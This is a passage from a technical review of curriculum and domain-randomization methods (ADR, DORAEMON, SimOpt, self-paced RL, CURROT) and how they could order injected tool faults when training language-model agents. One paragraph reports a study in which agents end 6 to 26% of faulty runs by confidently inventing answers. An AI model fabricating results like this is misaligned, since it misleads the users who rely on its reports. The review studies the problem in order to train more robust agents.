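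$$\max_{q,\pi}\ R(\pi, q) + a\,\mathcal{H}(q) - b\,D_{KL}(q_{\text{old}} \,\|\, q)$$

The first term is the policy's average return, the second rewards breadth and the third penalizes abrupt change. DORAEMON requires a minimum success rate, while GoFlow trades return against breadth at a rate the engineer sets through $a$. The researchers tested each policy on 4,096 environments drawn uniformly from the full range, and GoFlow matched or beat ADR, LSDR and DORAEMON on every simulated task. It did particularly well where the solvable region was off-centre or oddly shaped, and the researchers deliberately chose very wide ranges to make this advantage visible. GoFlow's results also varied more, because the flow sometimes became unstable in training.

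### Fitting the distribution to a real robot

None of these methods uses information about the real environment during training. Chebotar, Handa and colleagues (2018), in *Closing the Sim-to-Real Loop*, built a method, SimOpt, that does. It trains a policy in simulation, runs it a few times on the real robot and records what happens. Then it looks for simulator settings under which the same policy would have produced the same observations:

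$$\min_{q}\ \mathbb{E}\left[ D(o_{\text{sim}}, o_{\text{real}}) \right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$$

$D$ measures the distance between simulated and real observations, such as joint angles and object positions, over an episode. As in DORAEMON, the second condition keeps each update small. The cycle then repeats with a policy trained on the new distribution. SimOpt needs no reward from the real robot and only partial observations. For example, it can use the position of a swinging peg without a measurement of the stiffness of the rope that holds it.

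In one SimOpt task, a robot arm had to swing a peg on a soft rope into a hole at a 45-degree angle. The first policy missed the hole. After two rounds of three real attempts each, the next policy got the peg in on 90% of 20 trials. In another task, a different arm opened a cabinet drawer in all 20 trials after one round. These trials compare SimOpt only with its own starting point, and wider randomization was tested only in simulation. In that test, policies learned to open the drawer when the cabinet's position varied with a standard deviation of 2 cm, but at 10 cm they reached the handle and failed to pull the drawer open. SimOpt started with narrow randomization and adapted to a cabinet 22 cm away in five rounds.

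The fitted settings reproduce the robot's movements but may not match the real physical values. Chebotar and colleagues found that their estimates of joint compliance and damping were partly correlated, since an error in one can compensate for an error in the other. If the robot only attempts the task at one table, SimOpt fits the distribution to that table, and it may be too narrow for use elsewhere.

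Later projects have kept the idea of fitting the training distribution to real data. *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (2025), on handling rope-like objects, replaces a wide uniform distribution with one inferred from a real observation. The researchers expect it to be narrower and to centre on the true values. *Dual Variational Autoencoders for Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer in Low-Cost Robotic Navigation* (2026) calls methods that use real-world data the most advanced kind of adaptive domain randomization, but itself uses a fixed distribution.

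### The signals compared

| Method | Signal | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| ADR | Successes at one end of one range | Parameters with an order, and a starting point the agent can master |
| Active domain randomization | How recognizable a randomized rollout is | A reference environment, and ranges that contain only solvable settings |
| DORAEMON | Estimated success rate under the next distribution | A yes-or-no test of success |
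| SimOpt | Distance between simulated and real observations | Real rollouts, and a simulator able to reproduce them |

A trainer who wants to randomize tool faults already has most of what is needed to learn the training distribution. The reference environment is the same task with working tools, and the verifier that scores a finished rollout also serves as the success test. Logs from live agents could stand in for real rollouts. The difficulty is again that kinds of fault have no natural order.

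### From ranges to probability vectors

If the random choice is between kinds of fault, the sampling distribution is a list of probabilities that add up to 1, so raising one lowers at least one other. For example, 70% of episodes might have no fault, 20% a timeout and 10% a stale record.

Such a list has no boundary to widen. When ADR raises the upper bound on friction, the simulator produces cubes with more friction than any before, and the next boundary test shows whether the policy can handle them. Raising the share of stale records from 10% to 15% makes them more frequent, but each one is as hard to handle as before. The trainer can test the agent on stale records alone, and a good score shows that it can handle them, but not which kind of fault to add next.

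DORAEMON's objective still makes sense for such a choice. Tiboni and colleagues point out that their formulation would allow discrete distributions, for instance over object shapes, although their experiments use only continuous ones. For *K* kinds with probabilities $p_k$, the entropy is

$$\mathcal{H}(p) = -\sum_{k=1}^{K} p_k \log p_k$$

Entropy is highest when all kinds are equally likely. If kind *k* has probability $p_k$ and the agent's success rate on it is $s_k$, the constraint becomes $\sum_k p_k s_k \ge \alpha$. Without the limit on step size, a standard calculation shows that the best probabilities are proportional to $e^{\lambda s_k}$, where $\lambda$ is zero if equal probabilities already satisfy the constraint and otherwise just large enough to satisfy it.

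Take an agent that succeeds in 90% of episodes with timeouts, 50% with expired credentials and 10% with stale records. Training on the three faults in equal shares gives an average success rate of 50%, which an $\alpha$ of 0.5 allows. With an $\alpha$ of 0.7, the shares become 61.6% timeouts, 26.8% expired credentials and 11.6% stale records. The agent gets the least practice with the fault it handles worst, which protects training from collapse. As the agent improves, the shares even out until they are equal and the distribution can't widen any further.

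What counts as equal also depends on how the designer divides the list of faults. Splitting timeouts into delays of 5, 15 and 30 seconds would turn three kinds into five, and timeouts would make up 60% of the faults instead of a third, though the tools have not changed.

A fault kind with zero probability can never enter the mix. Adding it would make the divergence from the old distribution to the new one infinite, which exceeds the limit on step size in both DORAEMON and SimOpt. The trainer would also have no episodes for estimating the agent's success on that kind. A robot's distribution can begin as a narrow peak because a Beta distribution gives every value in its range some probability. With fault kinds, the trainer would have to give each kind a small share from the start.

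Active domain randomization would transfer poorly to tool faults because it rewards its samplers when a discriminator can tell randomized rollouts from normal ones. An explicit error message makes a rollout easy to distinguish from one with working tools, even if the agent responds perfectly, so the samplers would keep earning rewards for faults the agent has already mastered. When a silent fault returns a plausible wrong value and the agent carries on, the rollout can look normal, so the samplers would earn little for the faults the agent is least likely to notice.

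Fitting to real data is simpler for tool faults than for robots, since the probabilities can be taken directly from how often each fault appears in the logs. This works least well for rare faults. If a fault affects one call in a thousand, a log of 500 calls has about a 61% chance of containing no example of it, and the fitted probability would then be zero.

Researchers who train language models on several types of problems already face the same choice between categories, and many treat it as a bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a gambler faces several slot machines ("one-armed bandits") with unknown payouts and repeatedly chooses which arm to pull. Each category is an arm, and the payout is some measure of how much the model learns from it.

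Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Curriculum for LLM Reasoning*, use the average size of the GRPO advantage, ignoring its sign. Each category *c* has a score $Q_t(c)$, a running average of these payouts, and the trainer draws categories with probability

$$p(c) = \frac{e^{Q_t(c)/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{Q_t(c_j)/\tau}}$$

where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the choice more even. For a problem that the model solves with probability *p*, the expected payout is $2\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. It peaks at 1 when the model solves the problem half the time, falls to 0.6 at 10% and at 90%, and vanishes when the model always or never succeeds. In the earlier example with one success in four attempts, it is 0.87.

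The method chose mostly easy problems at first and harder ones later, although it needs no ranking of the categories. The team trained two models, with 3 and 7 billion parameters, on number puzzles, logic puzzles, pattern puzzles and mathematics. On number puzzles of a difficulty left out of training, the smaller model reached 54.2%, against 47.9% with random order and 32.1% with a fixed order from easy to hard, so a fixed order can be worse than a random one. The larger model gained 3.4 points over random order on the logic puzzles but lost 1.1 and 1.8 points on the other two kinds of puzzle. The method therefore helped the smaller model, but its benefit for the larger one is doubtful.

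A curriculum reward that peaks at 50% success would keep favoring some tool faults that teach the agent nothing. Suppose a broken tool returns a right or wrong answer with equal probability, and the agent cannot tell which. The agent succeeds half the time whatever it does, so this fault keeps the maximum reward indefinitely. *Ladders of Thought* (2026) offers a way around this. Its reward is the model's current accuracy on a category minus a moving average of its past accuracy, which is close to zero when the model has stopped improving. But this reward turns negative when accuracy falls, so a category that the model is starting to forget loses priority just when it needs more practice.

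Most bandit curricula treat categories as independent. *Manifold Bandits* (2026) argues that they can be related, and suggests methods that account for how training on one group of problems changes what the model can learn from others. Fault kinds are probably related too. Practice with busy services may well help an agent handle timeouts, since repeating the call can solve both, but it could also teach the agent to keep retrying when an account stays suspended.

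## How does self-paced reinforcement learning move towards a target distribution?

DORAEMON spreads its distribution as evenly as the agent's success rate allows, so if the success rate stays high enough, the distribution ends up uniform over the preset range. That would be an odd end point for a tool-using agent, because real services don't time out, lose credentials and return stale records equally often. Self-paced reinforcement learning lets the trainer choose a target distribution. It starts from tasks the agent can manage and shifts towards the target as the agent improves. *Self-Paced Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, Belousov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method for robot control, adapting it from self-paced learning, a supervised learning technique that begins with the examples a model already gets right.

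### The objective

Klink, Abdulsamad and colleagues (2021), in *A Probabilistic Interpretation of Self-Paced Learning with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, gave the version that is easiest to compare with DORAEMON. After each batch of training, the method solves

$$\min_{q}\ D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{c \sim q}[J(\pi, c)] \ge \delta \quad \text{and} \quad D_{KL}(q \,\|\, q_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$$

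Here $\mu$ is the target distribution, $q$ is the new training distribution and $c$ is one setting of the task, such as the size of an obstacle. $J(\pi, c)$ is the expected return of the current policy $\pi$ at that setting, and $\delta$ is the lowest acceptable average return. As in DORAEMON, $\epsilon$ limits the size of each step.

The Kullback–Leibler divergence between two distributions is

$$D_{KL}(q \,\|\, \mu) = \sum_{c} q(c) \log \frac{q(c)}{\mu(c)}$$

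The divergence is the average, over tasks drawn from the training distribution, of the logarithm of how many times more likely each task is there than under the target. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and it is measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. The order of the two distributions matters. The divergence stays finite if training leaves out tasks the target contains, but it becomes infinite if training includes tasks that have zero probability under the target.

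If the target is uniform, minimizing this divergence is the same as maximizing entropy, so DORAEMON is in effect a self-paced method with a uniform target and a success rate in place of the return.

The 2019 version maximized return minus a weighted divergence from the target, and the trainer had to tune two numbers that controlled the weight. The performance floor later replaced both with one number, which is easier to choose because it is a level of performance. Klink and colleagues compared the two versions in 13 combinations of task and learning algorithm. The final rewards did not differ significantly, but the version with the floor often reached a good policy sooner, in one case after 59 iterations instead of 134. If the agent's performance drops below the floor during training, the distribution stays where it is until the agent recovers, whereas ADR would narrow the range.

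### A fault rate with a 5% target

Suppose 5% of an agent's tool calls go wrong in deployment, and the trainer makes a 5% fault rate the target. Each call either has a fault or doesn't, so for a training fault rate $f$ the distance to the target is

$$D = f \ln \frac{f}{0.05} + (1 - f) \ln \frac{1 - f}{0.95}$$

At a rate of 1%, the first term is −0.016 and the second is 0.041, so their sum is about 0.025 nats. The table also includes a hypothetical agent that makes ten calls per task. It solves 90% of tasks without a fault and 40% of tasks with at least one fault.

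| Fault rate in training | Distance to the 5% target | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 nats | 85% |
| 2% | 0.012 | 81% |
| 3% | 0.005 | 77% |
| 4% | 0.001 | 73% |
| 5% | 0 | 70% |
| 10% | 0.021 | 57% |
| 20% | 0.140 | 45% |

If training starts at a fault rate of 1%, with a floor of 75% success and a step limit of 0.004 nats, the first update can raise the fault rate to 2% and the second to about 3.4%. At 3.5% the agent's success rate falls to the floor, so the fault rate stops there until the agent gets better at recovering from faults. Once the agent solves about 53% of the tasks with faults instead of 40%, it can meet the floor at the target fault rate of 5%, and the next update raises the rate to 5%. The rate then stays there even if the agent keeps improving, because it has reached the target.

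Unlike self-paced reinforcement learning, ADR has no target distribution. It keeps raising the upper bound on the fault rate, to 10%, 20% or 30%, as long as the agent passes the boundary tests, up to any cap the engineers have set. With uniform draws between 0 and 30%, the average fault rate in ordinary episodes is 15%, three times the rate in deployment.

Which behavior is better depends partly on how much the trainer trusts the 5% estimate. A log with 25 failures in 500 calls is compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 7%. A 5% average can also come from a service that works perfectly for weeks and then fails completely for a day, and an agent trained only on independent faults at 5% has had no practice with a full outage. Widening gives some protection against such mistakes without requiring an estimate. A self-paced trainer has to build that protection into the target, for instance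 by aiming at 10%.

### Experiments with gates and balls

Most of the early experiments use a simulated point that must pass through a gate in a wall, and the gate's position and width define the task. In 2019, Klink and colleagues tested two targets, a single narrow gate far to one side and a broad mix of gates. On the narrow gate, two methods that trained directly on the target reached only a poor solution. Self-paced training reached a good one by starting with wide gates in the middle, then narrowing and moving them. On the broad mix, it reached the best solution faster than the other methods.

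They also trained a simulated robot arm to swing a ball into a cup, with a reward only if the ball went in. An untrained policy almost never succeeds, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. The self-paced method started training with bigger cups, and its final policies outperformed those of all four alternatives. But the published curves cover only the 10 best of 20 runs, because the algorithms sometimes failed to learn the task. The curves therefore give little information about how often the method works.

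*Self-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2020) adapted the method to standard algorithms for training neural networks, including PPO and SAC. The results below are average final rewards over 20 runs, from the 2021 paper, which repeated and extended these experiments. ALP-GMM is a curriculum that favors tasks on which the agent's performance is changing quickly, and GoalGAN favors tasks of intermediate difficulty.

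| Training method | Narrow gate with varying friction (PPO) | Narrow gate (SAC) | Catching a thrown ball (PPO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target only | 2.40 | 2.40 | 22.1 |
| Random tasks | 0.67 | 4.99 | not tested |
| GoalGAN | 0.66 | 1.34 | 42.6 |
| ALP-GMM | 2.43 | 5.11 | 46.5 |
| Self-paced | 8.45 | 5.67 | 53.9 |

The first column is the best case for the method. In the second, its lead over ALP-GMM and random tasks is no larger than the standard errors, which are 0.7 to 0.8. In the 2020 paper's version of that comparison, self-paced training scored 4.69 and random tasks scored 0.93, so the size of the advantage depends a good deal on the set-up. In the ball task, the target is a wide range of throws, and every curriculum did far better than training on the target alone.

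Klink and colleagues attribute the pattern to the other methods' lack of a target distribution. GoalGAN and ALP-GMM spread training over the whole task space. This suits a broad target but wastes most of the training when the target is narrow, and the waste grows with each parameter added to the task space.

Performance on the target task can drop while the training distribution is moving towards it. In another 2021 experiment, a robot arm had to reach around obstacles, and its reward on the target task fell between iterations 50 and 200. By then the training distribution had moved to small obstacles and hardly included the target. Someone who watched only the target score might have stopped the run.

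### Jumps and lopsided mixtures

Other researchers tested self-paced learning on Teach My Agent, a benchmark in which a simulated two-legged walker crosses a track of obstacles, and found that the method often did significantly worse than choosing tasks at random. Klink, D'Eramo and colleagues cite this result in *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and identify two faults in their own earlier objective.

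The divergence compares probabilities one task at a time and ignores which tasks are similar, so the curriculum can jump between dissimilar tasks. Suppose an agent now trains on tool delays of 0 to 5 seconds and the target is 20 to 25 seconds. Under this divergence, the halfway distribution has half its delays short, half long and almost none around 12 seconds, so the agent never gets the intermediate practice that a curriculum is supposed to provide. The early experiments did not reveal this because they used bell-shaped distributions, which shift smoothly from one place to another.

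The other weakness is that the performance floor applies only to the average, so a distribution can meet it by mixing very easy tasks with very hard ones. DORAEMON has the same weakness, as its impossible slopes showed. Suppose the target mix for the agent from the previous section is 20% timeouts, 20% expired credentials and 60% stale records. The agent handles 90%, 50% and 10% of these faults respectively, so its average success on the target mix is 34%. With a floor of 50% and no step limit, the formula for the best probabilities only gains a factor for the target share $\mu_k$ of each fault, so they are proportional to $\mu_k e^{\lambda s_k}$, where $s_k$ is again the agent's success rate on fault *k*. The training mix is then 38.8% timeouts, 22.4% expired credentials and 38.8% stale records. More than three quarters of the practice is on faults that the agent either nearly always or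 nearly never handles.

### Optimal transport and the distance between tasks

Klink, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning via Constrained Optimal Transport*, proposed a replacement called CURROT. It measures the gap between two distributions by the Wasserstein distance. If a distribution is a pile of earth, the Wasserstein distance is the least effort needed to reshape one pile into another, and the effort depends on how far each shovelful travels. For the variant they use, $W_2$, it is the square root of the smallest possible average squared distance. The objective becomes

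$$\min_{q}\ W_2(q, \mu) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi, c) \ge \delta \ \text{ wherever } q(c) > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad W_2(q, q_{\text{old}}) \le \epsilon$$

The floor now applies to every task the agent trains on, so easy tasks can no longer make up for hopeless ones. Delays would have to increase to 10 and then 15 seconds before reaching 20, since jumping straight to 20 would exceed the step limit.

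In practice, CURROT keeps fewer than a thousand sample tasks and pairs each with a sample from the target so that the total distance is small. Each task moves a short way towards its paired target sample, as long as the agent's estimated return stays above the floor. The estimate is a weighted average of recent results on nearby tasks. The sample tasks tend to collect at the limit of the agent's ability, much like ADR's boundary tests, but only along the path to the target.

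On the Teach My Agent benchmark, CURROT had the best average performance both when most tasks were impossible and when most were trivial, though its lead over ALP-GMM was statistically significant in only one of these scenarios. It also did best when walls made many target positions unreachable. GRADIENT, from *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning using Optimal Transport via Gradual Domain Adaptation* (2022), fixes the route to the target in advance and lets the agent's performance set only the speed. It fell well behind CURROT with the walls because it couldn't steer around the unreachable positions.

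All this relies on a distance between tasks, which somebody has to supply. Klink and colleagues tested three distances in a small maze where the agent had to reach a goal behind a long wall, with 20 runs for each. With the length of the shortest path, the agent's average return on the target was 0.62. With a straight-line distance, which in this maze also counted the height of the walls, the return was 0. The third distance was the difference between the returns a perfect agent would get on the two tasks. With this distance, CURROT also scored 0, though it reached up to 0.45 when the researchers forced the training tasks to stay varied, and GRADIENT scored 0.55. The researchers point out that two goals can be equally hard to reach and still require different moves.

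### What a tool-fault trainer would have to supply

The maze result suggests that success rate alone is a poor way to rank tool failures. An agent may do equally badly with suspended accounts and stale records, but it should switch tools when an account is suspended and check dates when records are stale. CURROT needs a measure of the distance between any two kinds of failure, not just a ranking.

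In the earlier example, a 50% floor on the success rate for every task excludes stale records, on which the agent succeeds 10% of the time. Their 60% share of the target then moves to the nearest permitted fault. If the designer says that stale records resemble expired credentials, the training mix becomes 20% timeouts and 80% expired credentials. If the designer says they resemble timeouts, those percentages swap. The agent doesn't train on stale records until its success rate on them reaches 50%, which may never happen if training on the nearest fault doesn't improve it.

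Curriculum methods can handle discrete tasks. GRADIENT's formulation accepts a list of probabilities like those for fault kinds, and Klink and colleagues built a distance by hand for a puzzle with 81,920 starting states, in which the agent had to fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box. Both CURROT and GRADIENT mastered the puzzle in all 20 runs, while training on the target alone worked only in some. But a sensible distance could be found for this puzzle because its states differed in the positions of objects and whether the door was open.

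The simpler, divergence-based method needs only the target shares, but these may be hard to measure because error counts in a log miss silent faults, which look like ordinary results. If the target gives stale records a probability of zero, the divergence prevents any training on them.

A search of preprints from January 2025 on found no use of self-paced reinforcement learning or CURROT in training language models. Work on both continues outside language models. *Causal-Paced Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) builds on CURROT, and *Self Paced Gaussian Contextual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps the divergence used in self-paced reinforcement learning.

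*Learning on the Job* (2025) describes the most similar method for language models. It starts with a set of target tasks and a large collection of training tasks, each with a verifier. The model helps choose which training tasks to practise on for those targets. Like self-paced reinforcement learning, the method trains towards a stated goal, but that goal is a list of particular problems, and the method does not have to estimate how often each kind will occur. A trainer could try something similar with faults by collecting recorded failures from live agents and choosing practice episodes to match them.

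## How can tool failures be ordered by severity?

To widen the range of tool faults the way ADR widens the range of friction, a trainer needs an order from mild to severe. Fault rates and delays seem to have such an order because both are numbers. Kinds of failure could be ordered by how much they reduce success, how visible they are, or what the agent has to do to recover, but these three orders often differ.

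### Rates and delays

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *BENCH2ROBUST*, tested Qwen3-4B, a small open model, at different fault rates on 402 customer-service tasks in a simulated shop. Their injector mixes nine kinds of fault. Before any training on faults, the model completed 64.3% of the tasks when the tools worked, 53.2% at a fault rate of 5%, 49.0% at 10%, 35.3% at 20% and 21.6% at 40%.

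Agents completed fewer tasks each time the fault rate rose, so the rate orders faults from mild to severe, measured by lost success. Raising the rate from 0 to 5% lowered completion by 11 points, while raising it from 5% to 10% lowered it by only 4 more. Part of this unevenness may be chance, since each figure with faults comes from one run and has a standard error of about 2.5 points.

The injector also limits each episode to five faults, with at most two in a row on the same tool. At the 40% rate, the team also tried a limit of three faults with no two in a row, and a limit of seven with up to three in a row. The model completed 23.9% and 21.9% of the tasks, respectively, compared with 21.6% under the five-fault limit. The first few faults apparently cause most of the drop in completion, so raising this limit step by step would add faults without making the tasks much harder for this model.

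**Delays.** A delay is also a number, but increasing it usually makes no difference to a language model until the client software times out. Suppose the timeout is 30 seconds and ADR has widened the delay range to 29. The next boundary test might hold the delay at 31 seconds for a whole episode. Every call to the tool would then fail, so the agent would go from a working tool to a persistent outage in one step.

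Drawing a new delay for each call makes the change more gradual. With a 30-second timeout, a quarter of the calls time out if delays are spread evenly between 0 and 40 seconds, and half do if they are spread between 0 and 60. Once the range extends past the timeout, widening it further only raises the rate of timeout errors. Bench2Robust and AgentRobustBench do not simulate the wait. Their injectors return a fixed timeout message, so in both, a timeout is a type of failure like any other.

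### Ordering by lost success

The most direct way to rank failures is by how much each kind lowers the success rate. Chen, Nguyen and colleagues broke down their results at the 40% fault rate by kind of fault. The last column shows the same model after reinforcement learning, with recovery advice in its prompt.

| Fault | Type | Tasks completed before training | Tasks completed after training, with advice |
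|---|---|---|---|
| Server error | Explicit | 6.2% | 34.8% |
| Malformed response | Explicit | 11.5% | 37.8% |
| Timeout | Explicit | 12.4% | 38.1% |
| Authorization error | Explicit | 13.5% | 36.1% |
| Changed parameters | Explicit | 14.9% | 40.0% |
| Rate limit | Explicit | 15.2% | 40.5% |
| Partial data | Silent | 20.6% | 33.6% |
| Stale values | Silent | 28.9% | 37.0% |
| Wrong values | Silent | 33.8% | 39.8% |

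For the untrained model, all three silent faults are milder than all six explicit ones. A trainer who followed this order would start with wrong prices and end with server errors.

One likely reason is that the injector's explicit faults stop the call from running, while its silent faults let the call run and change only the text that comes back. If the agent cancels an order and the confirmation shows the wrong amount, the order is still cancelled, whereas a server error leaves it open until the agent tries again. Completion also understates the harm from silent faults, because an agent can take all the right actions and still tell the customer a wrong number.

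The percentages don't isolate the effect of each fault, because the injector draws from all nine kinds within the same episode. At a 40% rate, a ten-call episode with a server error contains about three other faults. This mixing should blur the differences between kinds, so the 27-point gap between server errors and wrong values is probably real. But longer episodes contain more faults of every kind and may also be harder, so the exact figures are unreliable.

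Kraishan avoided the mixing by injecting one fault per run. A run counted as recovered if it left the simulated environment in the same state as a separate fault-free run of the same model on the same task. Models behave somewhat randomly, so even two fault-free runs matched only 63.3% of the time. The recovery rate was 60.4% with a corrupted value, 59.6% with a timeout, 59.2% with a renamed parameter and 39.9% with a missing tool.

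A timeout lowered recovery by about 4 points from the fault-free baseline, as did a corrupted value and a renamed parameter. These drops are within the normal variation between runs. Without the baseline, the timeout would seem to ruin 40% of runs. Only the missing tool clearly lowered recovery, which Kraishan explains by noting that it is the one fault no retry can undo. Timing may also have contributed. The tool typically went missing at step 5, while the timeout typically occurred at step 2, and runs stopped after 15 calls, so the missing tool left fewer calls for recovery.

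Ranking faults by effort gives yet another order. Compared with fault-free runs, runs with a timeout took about half a step more, those with a missing tool 1.47 more, and those with a renamed parameter 1.85 more. The renamed parameter added the most steps, though it was one of the least harmful faults.

Zhou and colleagues found little basis for ranking their six runtime errors by severity. Across 21 models, the differences between errors were small compared with the differences between models. The errors reduced accuracy by about 30 points on average, but the loss ranged from 17 points for one model to 58 for another. All six errors are explicit and transient, so the result suggests that the wording of such an error matters little, but it does not apply to silent or persistent faults.

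The Bench2Robust figures fit this pattern. The six explicit faults are within 9 points of one another. By contrast, completion under faults on one set of 114 shop tasks ranged from 15.8% to 56.1% across seven models. A trainer can reasonably treat explicit, transient errors as a single level of difficulty and widen only their rate.

### Ordering by visibility

A designer can put explicit faults before silent ones without running any episodes, since the injector either returns an error or doesn't. The best evidence for this order comes from ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues' benchmark for testing recovery. It has 400 tasks, each a chain or network of tool calls, and every task comes in one fault-free version and four faulty ones. The faults affect tools that the agent needs, and most tasks contain only one fault.

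The main measure is the recovery rate. It covers only the runs in which the agent met the fault, and counts how often the agent responded with a valid recovery: repeating the call, taking another route, or stopping when the task had become impossible. These are the averages over nine models whose prompt warned them that tools might fail:

| Fault | Transient | Persistent |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 81.4% | 38.1% |
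| Silent | 27.7% | 17.6% |

In ToolMaze, every model recovered from explicit faults more often than from silent ones, the reverse of the order in Bench2Robust. The difference is partly due to what each benchmark measures. An agent that continues with a wrong value has not recovered by ToolMaze's measure, but it may still complete the task in Bench2Robust.

But silent faults also reduced task success more than explicit ones in ToolMaze. Without the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77% of tasks with working tools, 49% with explicit transient faults, 27% with explicit persistent ones and about 6% with either type of silent fault. Task structure probably matters here, because ToolMaze passes the output of one tool to the next, so a wrong stock price can go through a currency converter and into an email. In a customer-service conversation, the agent may look up the same order again or never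 need the corrupted number.

*PlanBench-XL* (2026), which tests long plans over large collections of tools, measured how wrong values spread. Agents reused the value from a silently failing tool in 42.2% of cases, against 0% for explicit failures, where the error message contains no value to reuse. Explicit failures still misled some agents, which searched for tools to process the output that the failed tool should have produced.

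*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that the kind of fault can also matter more than the model. This seems to contradict Zhou and colleagues, but the two studies measured different things. The fabrication study looked at how agents fail, and found that they ended 6 to 26% of faulty runs by confidently inventing an answer. Agents invented answers when they accepted faulty data the first time they saw it, which cannot happen with an error message they recognize.

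As a scale, visibility has only two levels, and it doesn't predict difficulty within the silent level. In Bench2Robust, partial data are the easiest silent fault to notice, because important fields come back empty, but they hurt the untrained model most. The agent can't act on an empty field the way it often can on a slightly wrong one.

The order can also change with the prompt. Without the warning, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 30.0% of ToolMaze tasks with explicit persistent faults and 6.75% with silent transient ones. With the warning, it completed 42.5% and 43.25%, which closed the 23-point gap. A vaguer instruction may have no effect. When Kraishan asked two models to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, they noticed corrupted values 59.6% of the time, against 60.6% without the request. The placement of a message could also matter. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026)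 cites an engineering report on coding agents in which reminders worked worse as system messages than as user messages in early experiments.

### Ordering by the recovery required

Another approach ignores what the fault looks like and asks what the agent has to do about it. In Bench2Robust, the injector assigns each training episode to one of three scenarios:

- **Retry.** Every route to the solution stays open. Calls may still fail at random, but repeating them can work.
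- **Switch.** The injector blocks one tool for the whole episode, and another tool can do the same job.
- **Stop.** The injector blocks every route, and the agent should hand the case over.

The shop originally had 16 tools, and the team added five so that the agent would have alternatives. One of the five searches for a product by name and can replace the tool that looks products up by number.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues fixed the scenario in advance because random faults make recovery hard to judge. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the fault happens to clear on the next call, while an agent that made a sensible choice can score badly if the fault persists. With a fixed scenario, the right response is known from the start.

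All nine faults in the table above belong to the retry level, because the injector draws a new outcome for every call and by default never makes the same tool fail more than twice in a row. The level therefore contains faults with completion rates from 6% to 34%, and includes an authorization error that clears by itself, as in AgentRobustBench.

Other results support ranking faults that require switching tools as more severe than faults that a retry can fix. In ToolMaze, the recovery rate from explicit faults fell from 81.4% to 38.1% when the fault became persistent, although some of the persistent cases required the agent to stop rather than switch. In Kraishan's tests, only the missing tool clearly hurt performance. Bench2Robust offers no clean comparison. The untrained model completed 31.9% of tasks when it had the extra tools and some of them were blocked, and 20.1% with the original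 tools, but the extra tools may have made the tasks easier in general.

Retrying is also easier in these benchmarks than it can be in practice. In Bench2Robust, a call that returns an explicit error never ran, so repeating a cancellation can't cancel anything twice. A real payment service may take the money and then time out, and a retry could charge the customer again. The team acknowledges that it didn't simulate half-finished requests like this. When a tool that changes something times out, the agent may need to check what happened before repeating the call, which doesn't fit neatly into any of the three scenarios.

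Stopping has the least certain place in the order. In ToolMaze, recovery rates were higher on tasks with a direct substitute for the failed tool than on tasks with no alternative, which suggests that stopping is harder than switching. But an agent that gives up at the first error would handle every stop episode perfectly and fail the retry episodes. This problem is rare in robotics, where a policy that can turn a slippery cube has usually not become worse at turning a normal one. With tool faults, a good score at the hardest level can mean that the agent has lost the easier skill of retrying.

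### Choosing an order for a performance gate

Ranking faults by lost success isn't enough to set the stages of a gated curriculum, because the ranking changes with the agent. In the table of nine faults, the gap between the hardest and the mildest shrinks from 27.6 points before training to 6.9 after, and partial data moves from third mildest to hardest. The rank correlation between the orders before and after training is only about 0.2, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relationship.

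The order after training may be mostly noise. A ten-call episode has about a 40% chance of containing a server error, so about 160 of the 402 test episodes would contain one, and the standard error would be nearly 4 points. Either way, a ranking of the faults made at the start of training would soon no longer match how the faults affect the agent.

Ordering faults by the recovery they require is the better basis for stages. This order depends on what the environment still allows, so it stays the same as the agent improves, and the injector can record which response each episode requires. It is too coarse to use alone because it puts explicit and silent transient faults at the same level, although their recovery rates in ToolMaze differ by 54 points. Combining recovery with visibility gives the four cells of the ToolMaze table, with explicit transient faults first and silent persistent faults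 last. The two cells in between have no fixed order, as the results for Gemini show. A trainer doesn't have to choose between them. ADR already moves each bound separately, so the trainer could open both cells at the same time, each with its own test.

The stop scenario needs a different score from the others. No agent can complete a task after the injector has blocked every route, so a gate based on completion would never open. In their curriculum, Chen, Nguyen and colleagues instead check how often the agent hands over such cases, and also require that its results in the retry and switch scenarios don't get worse.

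Trainers can still use the drop in success to decide whether the agent has passed a stage, if they measure it separately for each kind of fault and compare it with fault-free runs of the same model. In Kraishan's tests, the agent would have failed a 70% recovery requirement even without faults, because two fault-free runs agree only 63.3% of the time.

These scores need regular updating, but a complete ranking takes many episodes. A trainer needs about 770 episodes for each kind of fault to tell apart two success rates near 50% that differ by 5 points, or nearly 7,000 for nine kinds. Checking one kind against a threshold takes far fewer, since 240 episodes, the size of the buffer in OpenAI's algorithm, give a standard error of about 3 points. A trainer could therefore skip the ranking within each stage, test each kind of fault separately, and raise the rate of those the agent already handles.

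## Do performance-gated fault curricula train more robust language-model agents?

NoisyAgent, the training method Chen, Cai and colleagues published in May 2026, works much like the procedure just described. Agents trained this way handle faults better than agents trained only on working tools. Most of the benefit seems to come from training with faults at all, and there is little evidence that the performance gate adds to it.

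### How NoisyAgent raises the noise

The method uses a separate language model to inject what the researchers call noise into both tool results and user behavior. The model returns tool errors, cuts results short, inserts wrong information or adds irrelevant details. It also makes the simulated customer speak vaguely, change their mind or ramble, without changing the task. Training starts without this noise.

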